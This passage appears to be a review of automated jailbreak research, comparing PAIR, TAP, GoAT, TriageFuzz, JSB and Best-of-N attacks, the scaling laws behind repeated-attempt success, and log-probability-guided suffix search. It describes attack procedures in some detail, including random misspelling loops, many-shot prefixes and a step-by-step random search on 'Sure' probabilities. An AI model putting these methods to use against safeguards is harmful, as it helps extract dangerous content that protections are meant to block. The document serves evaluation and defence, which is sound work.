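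| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

On the four GPT models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer queries. TAP also succeeded more often on Claude, but that may be because it tried more prompts. It averaged almost 120 queries there, whereas the experiment seems to have capped PAIR at 60, since PAIR averaged exactly 60 on Llama 2 without a single success.

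In this experiment, GPT-4 both guided the search and judged whether it had succeeded, so an attack could score well by finding replies that GPT-4 overrates. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted 13% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed no real ones. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP led PAIR by 40 points when GPT-4 judged the replies, but by 18 points when the researchers labelled them by hand.

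They also repeated the comparison using Llama Guard to replace unsafe replies with a refusal. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo barely changed, at 80%, while PAIR's fell to 22%. But on Claude 3 Opus, PAIR's success rate rose from 24% to 48% with the filter. A filter that only blocks replies shouldn't help the attacker, so results from a single run on 50 requests must vary a good deal.

To see which parts of TAP mattered, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, close to PAIR's 44%, even though they gave this version up to 40 fresh starts per request to make up for its smaller number of prompts. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4.

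Sending more prompts led to fewer successes. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that only ten leaves remain after each round, so off-topic prompts can displace on-topic ones.

### Would plain paraphrasing do as well?

Sitawarin and colleagues doubt that refining prompts this way achieves much. They argue that an attacker model proposes only the kind of text it would normally write, while a real attacker can send any string. They also say that PAIR and TAP succeed about as often as simple paraphrasing. If so, a developer who tests a model only against these attacks could overestimate how well it resists jailbreaks.

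Their evidence for the second point is a method that Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, compared with PAIR. The program asks the target to reword the harmful request in milder language, then sends the result back as a new question. If that fails, it asks the target to reword the new version. After five failures it returns to the original request, paraphrases it neutrally and starts again, for at most five rounds, or 25 attempts.

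The rewording step doesn't use the target's refusals or the judge's scores, so comparing it with PAIR is a fairly direct test of whether feedback helps. Takemoto limited PAIR to 25 attempts too and, for one set of questions, also sent each question 25 times without modifying it.

| Target and question set | Unmodified | Paraphrasing | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, forbidden questions | 34.4% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
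| GPT-4, forbidden questions | 46.9% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemini-Pro, forbidden questions | 55.9% | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5, harmful behaviours | not reported | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4, harmful behaviours | not reported | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini-Pro, harmful behaviours | not reported | 72.0% | 72.0% |

Paraphrasing clearly did better on GPT-3.5, and the two methods did about equally well on the other models. The GPT-4 scores for each category of forbidden question are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten questions per category and 130 in total. If so, 85.4% and 84.6% differ by one question.

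The GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence against PAIR than it looks. Takemoto also used each target as PAIR's attacker model, so that both methods used the same model to write prompts, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three attacker models that Chao and colleagues tried. Its weakness as an attacker can't explain the ties on the other two targets, though.

Many of the forbidden questions were also easy, such as requests for stock tips and help with political lobbying. The models answered a third to a half of the whole set without any attack. But PAIR did no better on the harder questions. In the illegal-activity category, GPT-3.5 refused every unmodified question all 25 times. Paraphrasing the questions got answers to 60.0% of them, while PAIR got answers to 26.7%.

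A more serious problem is the judge, which was GPT-3.5. Takemoto points out that repeated rewording can change what a question means. A lenient judge could then count an answer to a milder question as a successful jailbreak, which would make paraphrasing look more effective than it is.

Much of the paraphrasing's strength comes from having the target do the rewording. The success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 81.0% to 65.1% when Gemini-Pro reworded the questions instead, and the rate against Gemini-Pro fell from 83.3% to 67.1% when GPT-3.5 did. Because the rate fell in both directions, the drop can't be explained entirely by one model being a poor writer. Takemoto suggests that a model is especially good at producing wording that its own safeguards let through. Using the target this way also doubles the number of target queries, since each attempt takes one for the rewording and another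 for the answer.

The objection holds up well against PAIR, whose feedback loop did no better than blind rewording on GPT-4 or Gemini-Pro. That result fits the finding that PAIR's first drafts often succeed. The objection is much weaker against TAP, which Takemoto didn't test and which beat PAIR on every GPT model in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments. Keeping several versions of a promising prompt seems to help in a way that a single chain of corrections does not.

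### Sharing failures between branches

Later researchers have mostly kept the attacker model and changed what guides it. Chen, Nie and colleagues (*RL-JACK*, 2024) argue that an attacker model chooses each revision for its immediate benefit and is bad at planning several steps ahead. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate program that chooses which kind of revision to try next, and reported that across six models their attack did better overall than PAIR and four others.

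*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) replaces the tree with a graph. In TAP, a prompt's conversation history contains only its own ancestors, so two branches can make the same mistake. The paper's method, GoAT, connects the branches, so the attacker model can use recent attempts from neighbouring branches and combine ideas from several failures when it writes a new prompt. GoAT also gives each candidate a relevance score, where TAP only checks whether it is on topic, and sends the target at most the ten best in each round.

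On GPT-4, the graph made almost no difference. GoAT succeeded on 94% of 50 requests and TAP on 90%, a gap of two requests, and GoAT used slightly more queries (34.3 on average, compared with 28.8). On Llama 2 7B, GoAT succeeded on 20% and TAP on 4%, with about the same number of queries. Replacing Vicuna with Mixtral as GoAT's attacker model raised that 20% to 62%, a larger gain than the graph had given over TAP.

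Most of the TAP and PAIR figures in this comparison match those in Mehrotra and colleagues' paper to the decimal, so Akbar-Tajari and colleagues seem to have copied them. Their own GPT-4 judge was a July 2024 version, and a different version may have graded the older results.

The Claude 3 results for GoAT are unusable. One table gives a 68% success rate, while another gives 12% for what seems to be the same set-up. The first table also reports an average of 109.3 queries, although ten rounds of at most ten prompts allow at most 100.

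### Changing only the sensitive words

PAIR, TAP and GoAT let the attacker model rewrite the whole prompt. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes queries, because a few phrases usually cause the refusal. Its attack, TriageFuzz, is named after fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many slightly altered inputs until one breaks it.

TriageFuzz uses a surrogate, normally Llama 3.1 8B, to find the sensitive phrases, so it is a hybrid attack rather than a query-only one. A model computes attention weights in many separate parts, called heads. To find the head most closely tied to refusals, the researchers switched the heads off one at a time and picked the one whose absence most changed how the surrogate represented harmful prompts. The more attention this head gives a token, the more sensitive TriageFuzz rates it.

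The attacker model groups the highest-scoring tokens into one to three phrases and rewrites those, changing the surrounding text only to keep it fluent. If every new version fails, a simple classifier reads the surrogate's hidden states and gives each version a refusal score. The versions with lower scores then get more of the next round's rewrites:

share of rewrites ∝ exp(−refusal score / τ)

A small τ gives nearly all the rewrites to the best candidates, and a large τ spreads them out.

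The table shows success rates on three hosted models within 25 queries per request. GPTFuzz is an older attack that mutates human-written jailbreaks.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 52.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| TAP | 58.0% | 52.0% | 24.5% |
| PAIR | 74.0% | 61.5% | 28.0% |
| TriageFuzz | 94.0% | 84.0% | 80.5% |

The difference on Claude is large, but all these scores come from one automatic judge, and the researchers didn't check them against a large set of human labels. A version that randomly chose which phrases to rewrite did worse on the three models it was tested on, so the surrogate does seem to find phrases that matter.

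PAIR beats TAP on all three models here, the reverse of what Mehrotra and colleagues found. The limit of 25 queries may be part of the reason. With TAP's original settings, the first two rounds can take 20 queries, and TAP doesn't discard any prompts for low scores until the second round ends. That can leave only five queries for refining the prompts it keeps.

### A judge that explains the failure

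PAIR's judge returns a yes or a no, and TAP's returns a number from 1 to 10. Neither result shows what was wrong with the reply. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) presents an attack called JSB that gives the attacker model a more detailed diagnosis.

JSB's judge is Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing any text. In one call, it estimates whether the reply refused, complied or did something in between, and how relevant, specific and complete the reply was. The program combines two of these estimates into a score between 0 and 1:

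score = probability that the reply engages with the request × specificity

Multiplying them means that a willing but empty reply gets a low score.

JSB runs six conversations in parallel, and the diagnosis determines what each one does next. If the score has improved and the target is engaging with the request, the attacker model works on the reply's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise, it switches to a different strategy from a short list. A conversation that has used up the list restarts from the best attempt in any of the six.

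#### The comparison at equal budgets

Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies as it runs. All four used Mixtral as the attacker model and were allowed ten queries to the target per request. HarmBench's classifier, which none of the attacks used during their searches, judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows success rates on 100 AdvBench requests.

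| Attack | Five open models (average) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58.8% | 22% | 39% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 62% | 67% | 15% |
| JSB | 84.4% | 66% | 78% | 19% |

This comparison is better controlled than the earlier ones because it fixes the attacker model and the target queries and uses an independent judge. JSB came first in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over TAP on the hosted models is less certain, because with 100 requests per model, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

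JSB's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40. TAP reached 25% with 40 queries.

The budgets are equal only in target queries, not in calls to the attacker model or the judge, and TAP makes some of those calls for prompts it never sends. The ten-query results come from the start of longer runs, and someone who knew in advance that only ten queries were available might set up PAIR or TAP differently.

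The ranking also depended on the attacker model. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna and attacked Qwen2.5-7B again, JSB fell from 86% to 78%, PAIR from 57% to 37% and TAP from 76% to 32%, which put TAP slightly behind PAIR. A comparison with only one attacker model can therefore be misleading about which search method is better.

A good judge is useful to defenders too. When Tan and colleagues used Jev to filter Qwen2.5-7B's replies, the success rates of all four attacks fell to between 1% and 4%. For JSB this was almost guaranteed, since the attack looks for replies that Jev scores at 0.7 or more and the filter blocks everything from 0.5 up. The drop for TAP, from 76% to 4%, is more informative because TAP's search didn't use Jev. But the researchers applied the filter only to the final prompts, so none of the attacks could search for a way around it.

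It is less clear that the diagnosis explains JSB's lead. With only five queries, JSB was already 12 to 14 points ahead of the best rival on three of the open models. If its six conversations take turns, the first five queries are all opening prompts, written before the attacker model has received any feedback, so the early lead must have another cause. JSB starts its conversations with four different strategies, which may produce more varied first drafts. Jev also chooses which prompt to submit when none has reached the stopping score, so it may just be better at picking the one that worked.

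## Why does repeating a request with random changes work?

Takemoto's blind paraphrasing did about as well as PAIR on two of three hosted models, which suggests that an attack can succeed without using feedback from failed attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took this idea much further in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack repeatedly sends the same request with different random misspellings until the target answers. It uses no attacker model and doesn't look for better wording.

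### How the attack works

For text, the program shuffles letters inside words, changes the case of some letters, and occasionally replaces one character with another, leaving the request readable to a person. It sends this version to the target, and a judge (GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions) decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the program makes new random changes to the original request and tries again. It stops at the first success or after N attempts.

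No attempt depends on an earlier one, so an attacker can send them all at once. PAIR and TAP use the replies from one round to write the next prompts, so their rounds must run in order.

Hughes and colleagues used 159 direct requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each. An automated judge will make mistakes over so many replies, so people checked every reply it flagged. A reply counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if that information was incomplete. This standard is fairly lenient, although Hughes and colleagues say most of the successes were detailed.

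A mistaken flag also ended the search for that request. To make such flags rarer, the program ignored replies that were very short, repeated the request, or tried to decode the misspellings. If a person still overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even if most of its 10,000 attempts were unused. The final success rates may therefore be slightly too low.

| Target | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Cost, N = 100 | Cost, N = 10,000 |
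|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | $3 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | $13 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | $34 | $3,428 |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each of 159 requests once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

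The costs include both the target and the judge, and for the cheapest targets the judge makes up about 95% of the total. They are rough because they assume spending rises in proportion to N, while a real search sends fewer queries over time because it stops retrying requests that have succeeded. Even so, the returns clearly diminish quickly. On GPT-4o, the first $9 gets an attacker to a 49% success rate, and another $857 adds 39 percentage points.

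Best-of-N also uses far more queries than a search that learns. TAP succeeded on 94% of its requests to GPT-4o, with an average of 16 queries per request. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Best-of-N is attractive because it is very simple to implement and also works on images and speech. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 56% of requests sent to GPT-4o as pictures of text and 71% of those sent as speech.

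The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The success rate was only 5% against Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, but it rose to 67% when the researchers added a system prompt written for the attack. They switched off the optional safety filter in Google's API, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Researchers have since tried a version with random prefixes against safeguard classifiers.

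### What the random changes add

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, which is why Llama 2 eventually answered some of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged. Perhaps Best-of-N works only because it makes so many attempts, and the misspellings make no difference.

Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each request 500 times unchanged. They swap the percentages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their discussion of the results, so the figures for random changes below come from their cost table. They report the baselines only as ratios, and the last column assumes that each ratio goes with the percentage reported beside it, not with the model named there.

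| Target | 500 attempts with random changes | Ratio to unmodified requests | Implied rate, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 3.5 | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6% | 22 | about 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.5% | 3.5 | about 7% |

Plain repetition accounts for part of the success on GPT-4o and very little of it on Claude.

Setting the temperature to zero also helps separate the effect of changing the request from that of random sampling, because the model then almost always chooses the most likely token. Repeating an unmodified request at temperature zero gained almost nothing, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Best-of-N still worked at that setting, with a success rate only 0.7 points lower on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Changing the request can therefore replace much of the randomness from sampling.

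#### Lucky prompts

A misspelled prompt that works once often fails when sent again. Hughes and colleagues resent each successful prompt 100 times and reported harmful replies about 20% of the time overall. Their detailed results give 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. For text, the average ranged from 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, prompts tended to work either nearly every time or never.

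"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" concludes that the attack exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable jailbreaks. Most individual prompts are indeed unreliable, but successful prompts worked again 46% of the time, which is still remarkably high. Half the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not succeeded after 250 attempts, so for those requests a typical attempt had a chance well below 1%. Some misspellings must be much better than others, because if they were all equally good, a successful one would have no better chance than that on its second try.

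Nobody knows why some random changes work better than others. Hughes and colleagues found no clear link between the changes that worked and the subject of the request. They also gave the models lists of successful and failed prompts, and the models failed to identify what distinguished them.

Random changes to a request can help an attacker even if most of them make it less likely to succeed, because a few good versions can raise the average chance of success. Suppose each version has its own chance of success, and m is the average over all versions. If every attempt uses a new random version, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − m)^N, so only the average matters. For example, suppose the unmodified request succeeds 0.01% of the time, while one version in a hundred succeeds 30% of the time and the rest never do. Then m is 0.3%, and after 500 attempts the attacker has a 78% chance of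 at least one success with random changes, compared with 5% without them.

It also follows that after a failed attempt, a new version is more likely to succeed than another try with the old one. If m is the average success chance across versions, two attempts with different versions both fail with probability (1 − m)². Two attempts with the same version both fail with probability (1 − m)² plus the variance of the success chance between versions, because a version that fails once is more likely to fail again. Biroli (2026) proves in *Escaping Alignment* that, for any fixed number of attempts, using new versions never does worse on average than repeating old ones.

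### The scaling law

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described the success rates of most models well:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The logarithm is the natural one. The left side is zero when the success rate is 100% and grows as the rate falls. This relationship is a power law, meaning that one quantity changes as a fixed power of another, and it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The constant a sets the height of the line, and b sets how quickly extra attempts raise the success rate.

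The two constants for Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow from any two points in the table of results:

- At N = 100, the success rate is 41.2%, and −log(0.412) = 0.887.
- At N = 10,000, it is 78.0%, and −log(0.780) = 0.249.

Multiplying N by 100 divided −log(ASR) by about 3.57, so 100^b = 3.57, which gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. At N = 1,000 the formula gives −log(ASR) ≈ 0.47, or a success rate of about 62%, compared with the reported 62.7%.

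The match is less impressive than it looks, because the figure for N = 1,000 comes from the same experiment. Hughes and colleagues ran one long search per request, then resampled its recorded failures and successes to estimate how shorter searches would have gone.

The formula also implies that the success rate approaches 100% as N grows. Hughes and colleagues say only that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, and their data don't support a stronger claim. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead uses a saturating exponential to relate success to the attacker's computing resources for four types of attack, including sampling. This curve levels off at a ceiling, which could be below 100%.

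### Why an average behaves differently from a single request

The power law is surprising because independent attempts should make the chance of failure shrink exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every additional 100 attempts cut the chance that all of them have failed by 63%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found that each individual request does follow the exponential. The slow curve appears only in the average over requests of different difficulty.

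Three made-up requests show how this happens. Their chances of success per attempt are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the table gives the chance that each is still unanswered after N attempts.

| N | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 74.8% |
| 100 | <0.01% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | <0.01% | <0.01% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

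The average failure rate falls slowly over the first 1,000 attempts because some harder requests still haven't succeeded. By 10,000 attempts, even the hardest request has almost certainly succeeded, so the average drops sharply.

In a larger set of requests, nearly all those with a per-attempt success chance well above 1/N will have succeeded after N attempts, while few with a chance well below 1/N will have. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests whose chance is below 1/N. If success chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this share would be 1/N. The exact average failure rate would be 1/(N + 1), which follows a power law for large N even though each request's chance of still having failed declines exponentially.

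Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general version. If the share of requests with a success chance below x shrinks like x^b as x approaches zero, the average failure rate after N attempts shrinks like N^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a true power law requires very hard requests to be distributed this way. The result also applies to −log(ASR), which nearly equals the failure rate once most requests have succeeded.

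This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with success growing faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack could succeed on every request within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

It also means that b describes the list of requests as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that form a neat line.

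### The 2026 dispute

Whether the power law holds at larger N depends on how many very hard requests there are. Researchers can't observe this directly, because after 10,000 attempts a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt looks the same as one that will never succeed. Three studies from 2026 make different assumptions about it and get different curves.

| Study | Targets | What varied between attempts | Growth in success |
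|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.1 8B | The prompt and the reply | Power law |
| Halder and colleagues | Llama and OLMo models, one stronger GPT model | The reply | Power law, or exponential under a strong attack |
| Biroli | Five open models with 3–9 billion parameters | Mostly noise added inside the model, and the reply | Faster than any fixed power law |

#### A fixed exponent

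Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters:

density at p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

Averaging the chance of failure over this distribution gives, for large N,

1 − ASR ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

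where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means that many requests are nearly impossible, so the failure rate falls slowly. One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round and links a small α to rapidly growing risk.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks. One was the misspelling attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The others were ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to write jailbreaks.

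The ranking of the attacks depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random misspelling. By 15 attempts misspelling had overtaken it, and at 1,000 the success rates were 93% for misspelling and 75% for ADV-LLM. Anyone testing with a single attempt would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the greater danger.

#### A turn to exponential growth

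Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, add an exponential term:

1 − ASR ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

μ depends on the safest requests in the set. If some have a chance of a harmful reply arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the formula is an ordinary power law. If even the safest request has a 1% chance, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential term dominates after a few hundred attempts.

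Halder and colleagues drew many replies to the same prompt, sometimes after adding text built with GCG or AutoDAN. As the number of replies grew, failure rates on the Llama and OLMo models followed a power law without the added text and fell exponentially with it. They explain the exponential drop by saying that a strong attack gives every request some minimum chance of success. On the GPT model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the failure rate stayed close to a power law even with the added text, so the exponential drop may require an attack that is strong relative to the model's safety training.

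#### A drifting exponent

Biroli disagrees with both studies. In Biroli's model, each request has a baseline barrier to a harmful reply, and each random version adds another barrier of random height. After averaging over versions, the chance of success per attempt is e^(−E), where E is the request's overall barrier. If E follows a bell curve across requests, as it approximately does in this model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law needs. The failure rate then falls faster and faster. For large N, the exponent at any point on the curve grows roughly as

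exponent ≈ (log N − μ_E) / σ_E²

where μ_E is the average barrier and σ_E measures how much requests differ.

To test this, Biroli made 10,000 noisy versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests for two Qwen2.5 models. The measured exponent was 0.1 at two attempts and passed 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

The early part of that rise is consistent with Feng and colleagues' Beta law, whose curve also starts out flat and reaches its final exponent only when N is well above β. Better evidence against the law is that the measured exponent showed no sign of settling. Biroli's model also forecast more accurately. Biroli fitted both models to at most 100 versions per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Biroli's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 and the Beta law's by a factor of about 1.9.

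On the 3-billion-parameter model, the factors were 1.2 and 1.7, but the two forecasts agreed until fewer than one request in a thousand remained, which is less than half a request in a set of 400.

Biroli attributes the exponential growth to the hardest request in any finite list. Once every other request has succeeded, the remaining failure rate comes only from that request and declines exponentially, as in the last row of the made-up example. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the failure rate, which happened later in larger subsets.

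This is convincing for the Qwen data, but it doesn't show what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments. A strong suffix could well raise the minimum chance for every request. That would look the same as a short list with one hardest item, and telling them apart would require repeating the experiment with a longer list. Biroli didn't test suffixes and says only that the crossover is "consistent with" a finite dataset.

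#### The judge can create the curve

A judge's mistakes can also produce an exponential trend. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies to every request as successes, each attempt has at least a 1% measured chance of success, so the measured failure rate must eventually fall exponentially as attempts increase.

Biroli's results suggest that the choice of judge matters. The main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of replies, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. In a human audit of 500 replies, only 14% of those Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. With Granite as the judge, the hardest request on the smaller Qwen model began to dominate after about 100 attempts. With HarmBench's classifier, that point lay beyond the experiment's 10,000 attempts, at around 20,000 according to Biroli's model.

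Biroli's forecasts were still the more accurate ones under stricter judges, so false positives don't explain the whole disagreement with Feng and colleagues. But the number of attempts at which growth turns exponential may depend more on the judge than on the target. Halder and colleagues used a small open model, Mistral-7B, as their judge.

#### What the hosted models show

Biroli tested only open-weight models. Most of the experiments added noise to the embeddings, which an attacker can't do through an API, although a smaller run with misspellings fitted the same general model. Biroli also set the noise so that the median request had a 1–5% chance of success per attempt, much higher than for many requests to the hosted models.

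The success rates that Hughes and colleagues report allow a rough check on hosted models. The table gives two exponents for each tenfold increase in N. One is calculated from the failure rate, which both Feng and colleagues and Biroli use, and the other from −log(ASR), which Hughes and colleagues use.

| Target | Failure rate, N = 100 to 1,000 | Failure rate, N = 1,000 to 10,000 | −log(ASR), N = 100 to 1,000 | −log(ASR), N = 1,000 to 10,000 |
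|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The exponent of the failure rate drifts upwards on five of the six models. The exception is Claude 3 Opus, where Hughes and colleagues attribute a plateau to replies that people reclassified. But the drift is small, and it mostly disappears when −log(ASR) is used instead of the failure rate. Up to 10,000 attempts, the original formula fits four of these models very well.

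This is consistent with Biroli's model, in which the exponent rises slowly when requests differ greatly in difficulty, as these seem to. But it does mean that the rapid drift on small Qwen models is a poor guide to the hosted models.

### Forecasts from small samples

Developers would like to know what an attacker could achieve with 10,000 attempts without running all of them. Extrapolating from each request's success rate in a small test fails because a request with no successes in 100 attempts is predicted never to succeed. Such a request could still have a 3% chance per attempt, which would make at least one success almost certain within 1,000 attempts.

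Feng and colleagues used their Beta law to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their largest errors were for misspelled requests to GPT-4.1-mini, where they predicted 89.4% with one judge (the true figure was 92.6%) and 82.5% with another (the true figure was 88.6%).

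Nine of their 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but one would expect it if the exponent rises as N grows.

Hughes and colleagues had a similar problem when they used results for up to 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text, their average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. They attributed this partly to their method treating requests that had never succeeded as impossible, so they tried giving those requests a small chance of success instead. This cut the error from 3.3 points to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for requests in images, it overestimated the final rate by 32 points on the same model and by 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

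Extrapolating from a small test to ten times as many attempts therefore seems fairly reliable, at least when many of the requests have already succeeded in the test. At a hundred times as many attempts, the forecast depends more on the assumed number of very hard requests. A developer who assumes a fixed power law is more likely to underestimate the attacker than overestimate them. A forecast can't correct for a lenient judge, because it predicts what that judge would accept.

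### Combining random changes with another attack

Best-of-N can start from a prompt that already weakens the target's refusals. Hughes and colleagues placed a fixed prefix before every request and applied the random changes to both. For the GPT and Gemini models, they used a version of PAIR in which GPT-4o revises one prefix until it works on several requests. This method didn't work on Claude, so they used many-shot jailbreaking instead, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

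The table compares both versions with a limit of 6,000 attempts. The last column gives the number of attempts the combined attack needed to match the final success rate of Best-of-N alone.

| Target | Best-of-N alone | Combined attack | Attempts to match Best-of-N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
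| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 218 attempts is about 28 times fewer than 6,000. The introduction to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* gives 274 attempts, which doesn't match the 28-fold improvement it reports in the same sentence.

The many-shot prefix succeeded on only 6.3% of requests when Hughes and colleagues used it without random changes. Neither the prefix nor the misspellings alone come close to succeeding on 74% of requests within 218 attempts, so the two evidently work better together.

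The attacker's cost falls less than the number of attempts does. The counts exclude the queries used to make the prefixes, though an attacker can spread that cost over many requests. On Claude, each of the 218 prompts also contains a hundred example exchanges, and the attacker pays for that text every time.

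## What do log probabilities give an attacker, and which providers still expose them?

An attacker using Best-of-N learns nothing from a failed attempt, because refusals look much alike. Log probabilities show how close the attempt came. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the model's chance of opening its reply with "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.2%. The model will almost certainly refuse both versions. An attacker who can only read the replies would need roughly 20,000 per version to tell the two chances apart reliably. With log probabilities, the attacker needs only one query per version, and the log probability of "Sure" rises from −6.9 to −6.2.

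Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, built a query-only attack on this signal.

### Random search on a suffix

The prompt has three parts: a hand-written template, the harmful request and an adversarial suffix. The template is meant to make the model begin with a sentence of agreement, and it stays the same for every request to a given model. Only the suffix changes during the search:

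1. The program starts with a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. It replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.
3. It sends the new prompt to the target and reads the log probability of a compliant first token, usually "Sure".
4. If that number has gone up, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous suffix. Then it tries another change.

Where GCG uses gradients to pick promising replacements, random search picks them blindly and needs only one number from each reply.

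Log probabilities let an attacker build on gains too small to notice from the responses alone. If the chance of "Sure" starts at one in a million, its log probability is −13.8. If each accepted change adds 0.2 to the log probability, 66 changes bring the chance above 50%. After the first 33, the chance is still below 0.1%, so an attacker without log probabilities would have seen almost nothing but refusals and had no reason to continue in that direction.

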